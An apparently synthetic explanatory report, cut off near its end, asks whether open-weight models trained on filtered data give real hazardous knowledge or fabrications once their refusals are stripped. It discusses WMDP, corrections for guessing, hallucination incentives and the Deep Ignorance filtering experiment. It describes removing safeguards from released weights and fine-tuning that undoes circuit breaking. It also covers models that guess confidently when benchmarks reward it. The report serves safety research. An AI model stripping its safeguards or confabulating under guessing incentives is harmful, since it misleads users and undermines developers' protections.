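# Real Capability or Fabrication? Open-Weight Models Trained on Filtered Data After Their Safeguards Are Removed

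## What the question is and the terms it needs

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run privately and alter. To guard against misuse, some developers remove text on hazardous subjects, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens, from the training data, and then train the model to refuse dangerous requests. But anyone who has the parameters can remove the refusals. The model may then give long, confident-sounding answers about a subject that its developer filtered out of the training data.

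The filtering may have failed, so that the model had knowledge of the subject all along, or the model may have little such knowledge and have made the answer up. Anyone estimating the danger of the release has to decide which explanation is right, or find a third, and the text of the answer alone is seldom enough to tell.

### Where knowledge and refusals come from

A language model is a large network of numerical parameters, called weights, which training adjusts step by step. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide training into two main stages. In pretraining, the model acquires a broad base of information from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training needs less computing power and more human labour. Developers train the model further on chosen examples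 and reward the answers that people prefer, and they usually teach it to refuse during this stage.

In this report, a refusal means declining to answer because the request looks harmful. A refusal is not evidence that the model knows the answer, because a model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents will do so whether it could have answered well, badly or not at all. Once the refusals are removed, the model may turn out to know little about the subject.

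Pretraining data filtering acts on the earlier stage. Before training begins, the developer removes documents or words on a chosen topic so that the model never learns from them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, explains in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that "even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to be helpful" if it is ignorant of the dangerous subject ("jailbroken" means that someone has got past its refusals). Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, likewise argue that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. This is close to true by definition, but the premise that filtering kept the model from learning the capability is doubtful. Tse and colleagues concede that research has not yet established which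 training text leads to which capabilities, so a developer who has deleted every document on a list cannot be certain that the model lacks the capability. Outsiders often cannot check this either, because developers may not publish the details. OpenAI, for example, reported filtering the data for its gpt-oss models but, according to EleutherAI, did not describe its method or how much it removed.

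The main alternative to filtering is unlearning, which means training or editing a finished model so that it loses, or appears to lose, knowledge it already had. The definition includes "appears to lose" because Tse and colleagues report that unlearning techniques have tended to obscure hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. One way to compare filtering with unlearning is by tamper resistance, which is how much further training a model withstands before an unwanted capability appears or returns.

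A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen inputs and outputs and enforce its rules on users. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), none of these methods gives reliable assurance once the weights are public. The developer also cannot recall a release. A safeguard-stripped model is one that somebody has altered after release so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can publish such a version for ordinary users to download. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones in capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, puts the lag at "only several months".

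### Four questions about one answer

Whether a model helped someone, rather than just answered them, depends on four separate questions: whether the model complied, whether the answer is correct, whether the person can use it, and whether it adds anything to what they could have found anyway.

Compliance means giving an answer instead of refusing, whether or not the answer is correct. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests too readily, labels a response compliant if it provides the requested information or attempts to address the user's intent through reasoning, explanation or a hypothetical scenario. It labels a response that looks helpful but withholds the core information as a refusal. The criteria don't include accuracy, which is reasonable in a study of over-refusal, where the problem is unwillingness to answer. But under the same criteria, a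 fluent fabrication from a model whose safeguards have been removed would count as fully compliant.

The usual word for such inventions is hallucination, which Bengio and colleagues define as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as factual. "Confabulation", meaning a fluent, confident answer that the model has invented, suits this report better. A model that lacks knowledge can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying "I don't know". The literature calls this refusal too. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of fine-tuning and hallucination, reports under the heading of refusal how models handle questions about invented concepts and non-existent relations, where declining is the right response. A model that refuses on grounds of harm may or may not know the answer, while a model that honestly abstains does not know it. A reader who sees a "refusal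 rate" in a table therefore has to check which of the two the researchers counted.

Filtering may remove a model's hazardous knowledge without removing its willingness to comply with harmful requests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models without hazardous biology text. They conjecture that filtering is a poor defence against propensities, including attempted compliance with harmful requests. A model can show a propensity without any precise knowledge. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small subset of its training documents, so removing those documents can remove the facts. This is speculation, meant to reconcile their results with less encouraging ones on toxic text. If they are right, a filtered model without its refusals would tend to comply with harmful requests but give incorrect answers.

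Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with other available resources, such as the internet. It depends on the person as well as the model, so a correct answer may still be of no use to the person who receives it. Bengio and colleagues record a continuing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or let novices do what they otherwise could not. A trained biologist, who needs the model least, may notice an invented figure and replace it. A novice cannot tell the invented figure from the real one, and Bengio and colleagues note that users tend to trust confident-sounding output without much scrutiny.

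The last of the four questions concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and public sources already allow. O'Brien and colleagues apply the idea to models that can search the web. They remark that if a search tool could supply the dangerous text, the person could have used the tool directly, so the model probably offers limited uplift. This argument is slightly incomplete, since a model may find, select and explain material that the person would have missed. But it does show that a correct answer may add little risk, for example if it only paraphrases a textbook.

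When a model complies but its answers are wrong, the result is confabulated uplift, meaning apparent help that disappears once somebody checks the answers. A test that counts only compliance cannot distinguish confabulated uplift from real uplift.

### Where the answer could have come from

As a harmless example, suppose a developer removes every document about one city's trams from a large collection, then trains a model on the rest. A user asks how to get from the main station to the hospital, and the model names a line, a stop to change at and a journey time.

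The model may really know the route, in which case the developer was wrong to think that knowledge was gone. Perhaps the filter missed something, such as a hotel's directions page in another language. O'Brien and colleagues list filtering errors and multilingual web text among the known difficulties of the method. Or perhaps no document about trams survived, and the model worked out the route from street maps, hospital addresses and text about transport elsewhere.

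The model may instead lack the knowledge and have invented the whole answer. The line number is plausible because tram lines have numbers of about that size.

The remaining possibility is a mixture of real knowledge and fabrication. The model correctly explains that trams run less often on Sundays and that a stop beside a hospital usually carries the hospital's name, but it makes up which line to take and where to change. Most of its sentences are true, but a passenger who follows the directions ends up in the wrong suburb. This may be the case to expect on hazardous subjects when filtering works as intended, because developers try to remove only the dangerous specifics and leave general science in place. It is also the hardest case to grade, because someone who scores the answer sentence by sentence will rate it highly, while someone who checks the two or three details the task depends on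 will fail it.

A model can also answer correctly by using a text it is given with the question. In a closed-book test, the model answers from what it learned in training; in an open-book test, the researcher supplies a relevant text. Filtering limits what a model knows, but Tse and colleagues warn that it does not prevent the model from using dangerous information that someone supplies. If a filtered model answers correctly when given the timetable, it has shown that it can read the timetable, so only the closed-book result bears on whether the filter removed the knowledge.

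### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the evidence about hazardous knowledge in language models comes from one closed-book test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. Each question has four answer choices, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. A typical biology question is which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which is of routine interest in gene therapy.

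WMDP is a proxy benchmark. It tests safer knowledge related to a hazard, because public questions about the hazard itself would help the people the benchmark is meant to guard against. Li and colleagues collected questions on precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material, and had experts flag any that were too sensitive to publish. To test the proxy, they kept 122 sensitive biology questions as a private set and gave them to two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. Both models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent support for the proxy, though it comes from two models, one subject and one format.

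A low score is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues hold that a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, but a high-scoring model is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. O'Brien and colleagues add that real biological risk may depend on abilities the test leaves out, such as working with images or operating software tools. The benchmark is also a poor measure of marginal risk, since some of its biology topics, according to Li and colleagues, consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person can readily find online.

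For the puzzle about safeguard-stripped models, the test format matters more than any of this. Li and colleagues took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rated most probable as its answer, rather than having it write one. The model therefore cannot refuse, which is an advantage because it makes scores comparable between models that would refuse in conversation and models that would not. It also cannot abstain or write an invented paragraph.

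### Correcting for guessing

Since a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%, raw accuracy overstates knowledge. The usual correction supposes that the model knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If *g* is the chance of a lucky guess, its accuracy *a* will be

a = k + (1 − k)g,

and solving for *k* gives

k = (a − g)/(1 − g).

If a model scores 40% on questions with four choices, then k = (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.15/0.75, or 20%. Out of a hundred questions, the model answers 20 from knowledge, guesses at the other 80 and gets 20 of those right, so half of its correct answers are luck. The biology part of WMDP has roughly 1,200 questions, and on a test of that length sampling error gives the 20% a margin of about four percentage points either way.

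The formula's weak point is its assumption of random guessing. A model that could rule out two options on every question and guess between the other two would score 50%, and the formula would credit it with knowing a third of the answers when it knew none of them outright. Some correct answers can also be picked out without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. For that score the formula gives a *k* of 28%, which is higher than the *k* of the model in the worked example, even though the rule uses no biology.

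O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They made a subset of 868 questions by discarding those that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the choices together, and the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. A value of *k* from either of these is more trustworthy than one from the full set.

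Even a reliable *k* measures only how much the model knows. If *k* is 20%, the model does not know the answers to four-fifths of the questions, and on a multiple-choice test it has to guess at those. In open conversation it could admit that it does not know or make something up, and its WMDP score does not show which it will do.

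## Whether a model that lacks a fact admits it or invents one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to both stages of training. Pretraining makes some false statements statistically likely, and the usual way of scoring finished models rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

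### Why pretraining produces errors

The argument about pretraining starts from an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. Half of the examples are true statements from the training data and half are random errors. Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every piece of text, and one can count a statement as valid when its probability exceeds a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also generate errors:

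error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible false ones. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the training data at the threshold. It tends to be small after pretraining, because if it were large, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would reduce the model's training loss.

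The bound does not imply that every model makes errors. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes none, and neither does one that only recites error-free training text. But both fail to match the distribution of language, which is the goal of pretraining.

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from their name. For facts like birthdays, the error rate is at least roughly the singleton rate, the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. When many things in a sample appear only once, many others probably did not appear at all.

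The exact theorem subtracts some corrections, one of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 364 wrong dates, δ at zero and a hundred million examples, the corrections lower the guaranteed error rate from 20% to about 18%. With one million examples, they lower it to about 8%, so the guarantee is weak for small collections.

The theorem also assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Questions about a filtered topic violate this assumption, because the filter has made that topic rare in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when the assumption fails, and they list unfamiliar questions as another cause of error. It is therefore plausible that a filtered base model will invent answers about the missing topic, but the theorem does not prove it.

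### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. They blame benchmarks for the fact that models still guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives it partial credit at most.

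Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions and each has learned the answers to 60. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40 with a one-in-four chance of being right, gets 10 right and 30 wrong, and scores 70. The second ranks higher, although it has learned no more than the first and has given 30 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose to announce a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right then expects to score

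p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 50% the deduction is one point, and the guessing model falls from 70 to 40. At 75% the deduction is three points and its score is −20. The abstaining model scores 60 throughout.

The proof that guessing maximises a score is hard to dispute mathematically, but it is less secure as an explanation of why today's models guess, because it does not measure how far the pursuit of such scores has shaped any particular model. Kalai and colleagues are themselves cautious, writing that optimising for these benchmarks "may therefore foster hallucinations".

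### How far current models differ

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that measures knowledge and guessing separately. At its launch Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing firm that runs it, described 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" has an exact definition:

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

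This is the share of the questions a model did not answer correctly on which it guessed wrong instead of abstaining. The rate excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are false. In the example above, the abstaining model has a rate of 0% and the guessing model has a rate of 100%, because all 30 of its misses were wrong guesses.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The rates vary widely even though all four models are near the frontier.

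A model that stores more facts does not necessarily guess less often when it lacks one. On Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It missed 21% in total, which makes its hallucination rate, the share of missed questions that it answered wrongly, roughly 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably stores far fewer facts, has a rate of 8%. The rate can also vary within one model. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high, although its weights, and so the facts stored in them, are the same.

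Rates can also change quickly between versions. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis reported 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so these figures are not comparable with later ones.

The incentives that Kalai and colleagues criticise have begun to change, at least on this firm's leaderboard. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on the benchmark makes up 10% of the firm's Intelligence Index and avoiding hallucination another 5%. With those weights, the abstaining model in the example would earn 11 of the 15 points and the guessing model 7.

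Knowing that a filtered model lacks a fact is not enough to predict whether it will admit the gap. The benchmark counts refusals and abstentions alike as questions not attempted. This hardly matters for tax law, but on a hazardous subject a model could get a low hallucination rate through refusals alone, and the rate would rise once somebody removed the refusals.

### Obscure items and invented ones

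The AA-Omniscience figures do not distinguish facts that were absent from a model's training data from facts that appeared there once or twice. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases directly by asking models about artworks and research papers that do not exist, and about real but obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Both kinds of question were worded the same way. The experiment also included questions on obscure or fabricated matters in geography, history and science, for a total of 350 questions, 50 in each category.

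Models tended to abstain on the invented items and to give false answers about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented item has left no consistent traces in the training data, while an obscure real one has left some. In their view, these traces make an answer seem possible, and the model has an incentive to guess because a guess might be right. The experiment did not test this hypothesis by controlling the models' training data. Invented titles might also differ from real ones in some way that models can detect.

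GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often when it reasoned before answering, especially on obscure items, but the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less often.

Models also abstained much more on these short questions than in the main part of the study, where they had to write long answers and cite sources. That part used 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by further turns of conversation. Without web search, the average hallucination rate there was 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 and between about 76% and 80% for the open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI. These rates are shares of all the claims checked or, in programming, of all responses, so they are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis. A person seeking help with a complicated task is more likely to ask for a long answer than for a single fact.

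Most of the false claims attributed invented details to a real source. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning but no web search got the reference wrong in 28% of claims, while in 74% the cited work did not support what the model attributed to it. Fan and colleagues suspect that this is because a paper's title appears in many places online, while its detailed content usually appears only in the full text.

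### What an incomplete filter might do

The HalluHard experiment tested no filtered models, so this paragraph is an inference. If traces of a subject in the training data make a model more likely to guess, removing most of a topic could lead to more confabulation than removing all of it. Developers usually leave general science in the data, so the names of substances, organisms and techniques are likely to remain in ordinary textbooks and news reports. The filtered model would then be much like a model trained on a paper's title but not its contents.

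A filter can turn common facts into rare ones. Suppose a fact appears in 20 documents and the filter misses one document in twenty, independently. The chance that no copy survives is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The chance that exactly one survives, making the fact a singleton, is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. In the remaining 26% of cases, two or more survive. So this fairly accurate filter would leave the fact as a singleton slightly more often than it would remove it. Real misses are not independent, since a filter that overlooks one document in a foreign language will probably overlook others like it. That would leave some facts well covered and others absent.

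This inference may be wrong, because even removing a topic completely might not make a model abstain. A question about a real pathogen contains familiar words and fits with the biology the model did learn, so it may resemble a question about an obscure painting more than one about a painting that never existed. A model that tends to guess may also give some correct answers, because it may have learned the fact from a copy that survived filtering. To settle the matter, researchers would have to train models with different amounts of a topic removed and count abstentions as well as correct answers.

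### Models trained without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the first half of that experiment in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. They replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities throughout the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184, and left numbers and dates unchanged. Each name kept the same placeholder within a document, so a model could still follow who did what, but could not connect any of it with a real person. The software that found the names missed an estimated 10–13% of them.

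At each model size, from 135 million to 3 billion parameters, Cohen and colleagues trained a matched pair of models from scratch, one on the original text and one on the anonymised text. The training sets ranged from 2.5 billion to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far fewer than commercial models are trained on. They then fine-tuned both models on each test.

Closed-book recall collapsed. For a model of 1.7 billion parameters, average accuracy on two sets of factual questions fell from 34.1% to 2.9%. The researchers also tried weaker versions of the treatment:

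| Share of detected names replaced | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.1% |
| 50% | 20.9% |
| 75% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 2.9% |

The model kept about 60% of its recall when half of the detected names were replaced.

The anonymised models were also better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.091 instead of 0.128 after training on 2.5 billion tokens, and 0.076 instead of 0.104 after 20 billion. When the researchers supplied Wikipedia passages and allowed the models to abstain, the anonymised ones abstained on 19% of questions instead of 11% in one test, and 17% instead of 10% in another. They were also more accurate in those tests, at 44.9% against 35.7% and 63.4% against 52.8%.

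The model with almost no factual recall became more willing to abstain, but this may not ease the worry about filtered models, because the gains in calibration and abstention come from open-book tests, where the model had a text to judge. A filtered model questioned without any text would have to detect a gap in its own knowledge rather than in a passage. Cohen and colleagues report only accuracy for the closed-book tests, so the 97% of questions that the anonymised model failed could be confabulations, abstentions or any mixture of them. The same is true of the intermediate versions with 50% and 75% of names replaced, which would otherwise be a good test of whether traces encourage guessing.

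Anonymisation also differs from topic filtering in a way that probably favours abstention. It removes names everywhere, so the model never learns to connect a name with remembered facts. A model filtered for one hazardous topic still learns from the rest of its training data to answer questions about named things from memory, and it may try to do the same for the topic that was removed. The placeholders may also help, because the questions in most of the tests were anonymised too, and a string like PERSON184 marks where knowledge is missing. When Cohen and colleagues restored the real names in the questions, accuracy changed only slightly, but the models still had the supporting text.

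### Whether removing refusals also weakens abstention

The models in these studies still had whatever post-training their developers gave them. Removing a model's safeguards may affect abstention as well as refusal, since developers teach both mainly in post-training. If the two behaviours are closely linked inside the model, removing refusals could also make it less ready to say "I don't know". If they are separate, the stripped model would answer harmful questions where it had the knowledge and still abstain where it didn't.

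In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the two as distinct and study only abstention, using questions that have checkable answers and pose no safety problem. They found that prompting could easily change how often a model abstained. GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions by default, and 53% of those answers were wrong. When the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 29%, and 22% of those answers were wrong. The researchers then made it give its best guess on the questions it had declined. These guesses showed that abstaining had prevented 88% of the errors, but also more than half of the correct answers. The same instruction made Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, abstain on almost every question.

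Zong and colleagues also tried stating a scoring rule in the prompt: one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the answer has more than a 70% chance of being correct. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions, with an error rate of 36%. The stated reward for abstaining had the largest effect of any part of their method, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives.

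If a sentence in the prompt can change how often a model abstains by this much, a change to the weights might too. Fan and colleagues cite a warning from Song and others that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. That is a side effect of training for another purpose, so removing refusals could plausibly have a similar one. This evidence is indirect, because neither Zong and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues tested a model with its safeguards removed.

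Researchers could test this directly, without hazardous material, by asking the same model about invented paintings and obscure towns before and after its safeguards are removed and counting how often it abstains. If it abstained less often afterward, some of its new answers on hazardous subjects would probably be guesses that the original model would have withheld for lack of knowledge. The rise in compliance would then overstate how much knowledge the refusals had hidden.

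## The Deep Ignorance experiment: language models trained without hazardous biology text

A model stripped of its safeguards can only be inventing its answers if it lacks the facts, so it matters whether filtering keeps those facts out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models from scratch, with and without text on hazardous biology, and comparing what the models learned. The team came from EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Few groups outside the large companies run experiments like this, partly because of the cost, which for this one included a $476,000 computing contract.

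### The models and the filter

All the models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens in two stages. The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million web documents. The last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing, came from more web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and instruction-style questions and answers. O'Brien and colleagues put more science into this mixture than the published recipe they adapted, because they wanted the unfiltered baseline to have some relevant biology knowledge that the filtered models could lack. The filtered models differed from the baseline only in their training documents, so any difference in biology scores comes from the filter or from chance variation between training runs.

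The filter first flags every document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted these terms from the scientific papers behind the WMDP biology questions. A small classifier then labels each flagged document as containing either the target knowledge or only ordinary biology.

The strong filter deletes every suspect document without using the classifier, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier during annealing, where it deleted 4.96% of the documents and replaced them with suspect ones that the classifier had cleared. An extra-weak filter, which uses a more lenient classifier in both stages, deleted only 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents. Even when the classifier processed the suspect documents from both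 stages, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues chose to delete too much rather than too little, so the list of terms is broad. It includes "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies", and in a test that included web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged contained the target knowledge.

The number of relevant documents that the list missed is harder to estimate. It caught 98.02% of them in a test set made up of scientific papers and of versions that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The figure rose to 98.21% when the researchers added web pages, but they had drawn those pages from documents that the list had already flagged, so the test can't show how many relevant web pages it missed. Even if the list catches 98% of relevant documents, a fact that appears in 20 of them has a one-in-three chance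 of surviving in at least one, assuming independent misses. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's accuracy on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They infer that the filter caught enough from the fall in the models' test scores, and that inference depends on how well those tests measure knowledge.

### Multiple-choice questions that give away their answers

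The unfiltered model scored only 52.8% on the biology part of WMDP, the obvious test to use, while always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.

To test how often the answer can be guessed from the choices alone, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models the four choices without the question. The models picked the right one 55%, 51% and 50% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their correct answers had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180 (0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 × 1,273), so the questions that can be answered from the choices alone must be largely the same for each model. One of the 405 asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate, and its correct choice is both the longest and the most detailed.

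Some of these questions probably test knowledge as well. A model that knows biology can sometimes recognise the one true statement among four without seeing the question. This may be why the unfiltered model got 73% of the 405 right and the model with the strong filter only 49%. If length and phrasing were all that mattered, filtering should have made little difference.

Discarding the 405 questions leaves the shortcut-resistant subset of 868. The reported scores imply that the three models would still have got between 27% and 34% of these right without seeing the questions, so a model that knows nothing might score somewhat more than 25% on the subset.

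The other corrected test, a cloze test, measures the probability of each answer separately and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The researchers left out 197 questions that make no sense without the choices, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, leaving 1,076.

A longer answer is at a disadvantage here, because each extra word lowers the probability of the whole. If a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to each word of a three-word answer, the whole answer has a probability of 0.001. A one-word answer with a probability of 0.02 would score higher, even though each word of the longer answer is more probable. The researchers correct for this by dividing the logarithm of each answer's probability by the answer's length, which ranks the longer answer higher in this example.

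### What the filtered models knew

Guessing scores 25% on both corrected tests. MMLU, shown beside them, is a standard exam in 57 subjects. The last column averages the MMLU score with scores on three tests of everyday reasoning and reading.

| Model | Documents removed (pretraining, annealing) | Shortcut-resistant subset | Cloze test | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
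| Unfiltered | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Extra-weak filter | 0.9%, 2.0% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% | 55.8% |
| Weak filter | 8.4%, 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 8.4%, 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

On a cloze test of this length, a model that only guessed would score between about 22.4% and 27.6% in 95% of attempts. The weakly and strongly filtered models both score within that range. On the shortcut-resistant subset, both score clearly above the 25% expected from guessing. After the correction for guessing, the strongly filtered model appears able to answer 14% of the questions on the subset without guessing, and none on the cloze test.

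The cloze result is the better evidence of ignorance, because a multiple-choice score above chance can come from knowledge or from comparing the choices, and the cloze test has no choices to compare. The leaks that remain in the subset could also account for much of the 14%, since 35% is little more than the best of the larger models would have scored on the subset without seeing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues also searched for disturbances of the models' internal activity that would make correct answers more likely. The disturbances raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their cloze scores, and the researchers suspect that they brought out general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

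A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed so many exam-style documents that the model was unfamiliar with the format. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions from which they had removed hazardous biology. Both models gained about two points on the subset, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points.

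However, the cloze test is less sensitive than a multiple-choice test. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much stronger open-weight model, scores 72% on the full set of questions but only 46% on the cloze version. Part of that drop comes from the loss of shortcuts, but a model may also pick the correct answer from four options and still assign its exact wording a low probability. The unfiltered baseline appears to have learned only 15% of the cloze answers, so filtering could not lower scores much before they reached chance.

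A model can also score at chance while retaining hidden knowledge. The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* includes results for a model that learned the biology and then went through circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles a model's internal processing when the unwanted subject comes up. The version strengthened with adversarial training scored 24.4% on the cloze test, the same as the strongly filtered model. The cloze test alone therefore cannot show whether a model never learned the facts or learned them and can no longer express them.

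The extra-weak filter deleted less than 1% of the pretraining documents, yet the model's cloze score lost about 60% of its margin over chance. The filter was much more efficient than random deletion, presumably because its classifier picked out the documents richest in the target knowledge. The cloze result also means that EleutherAI has released a model of the kind the previous section called for, one that retains traces of a mostly deleted subject. The model's published scores do not show whether those traces make it more likely to guess.

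Filtering did little damage outside hazardous biology. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 points under the weak filter and 1.7 under the strong one. The higher general average under the weak filter comes mostly from a seven-point gain on one reading test, where scores range from 46% to 63% across the family of models, so filtering probably does not improve reading. O'Brien and colleagues also tracked school and college biology separately and found only minor effects on general abilities. If a filtered model confabulates, it will therefore have much correct biology to build its answers from.

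### What further training brings back

The best evidence that the filtered models lacked knowledge of hazardous biology, rather than suppressing it, comes from how fast their scores rose during further training. A little training should bring back knowledge that a model still holds, while a model that never had it must learn it from the new text.

O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on about 300 million tokens from the scientific papers behind the WMDP questions. The filtered models' scores rose but, according to the team's blog post, stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. The score of the model with circuit breaking returned to the baseline after a small amount of this training. The researchers estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much further training as the post-training defences did.

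Deep Ignorance then repeated the experiment with Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change. The Wikipedia text can hardly have taught the circuit-broken model the answers to specialised biology questions, so that model must have known them already. The filtered models' unchanged scores suggest that they had little knowledge to recover. This comparison separates hidden knowledge from missing knowledge much better than a single test score can, and it requires no hazardous text.

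The filtered models improved with further training on the biology papers but had not caught up with the baseline when the training stopped. In a University of Oxford press release, Stephen Casper, one of the study's lead authors, overstated this result by saying the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) understates it by describing this amount of training as what it takes to recover the lost performance.

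O'Brien and colleagues doubt that this much resistance is enough. They write that 300 million tokens "is not a very large amount", and it is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. Anyone able to do a little further training can almost certainly do more at small extra cost. In the blog post they avoid the word "robustness" because they do not expect filtering to withstand an unlimited supply of good data. They also note that a different method of attack might have worked better, so their measurements are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

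The researchers mainly hope that suitable data will be hard to get. Even the fairly harmless material in WMDP was expensive to create, and a collection of hazardous text might require much more expertise to assemble. This is plausible for a lone novice but less so for a well-funded group, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody understands how the effort of collecting such data relates to how well it works. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) later reported in *DETER* that actively suppressing a subject during pretraining, in addition to filtering it, makes the subject even harder to teach to the model afterwards.

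### When the prompt contains the missing text

To compare the models' closed-book and open-book answers, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP collection. They designed the questions so that an expert would know the answer and a non-expert would struggle without the abstract but find it trivial to answer with it.

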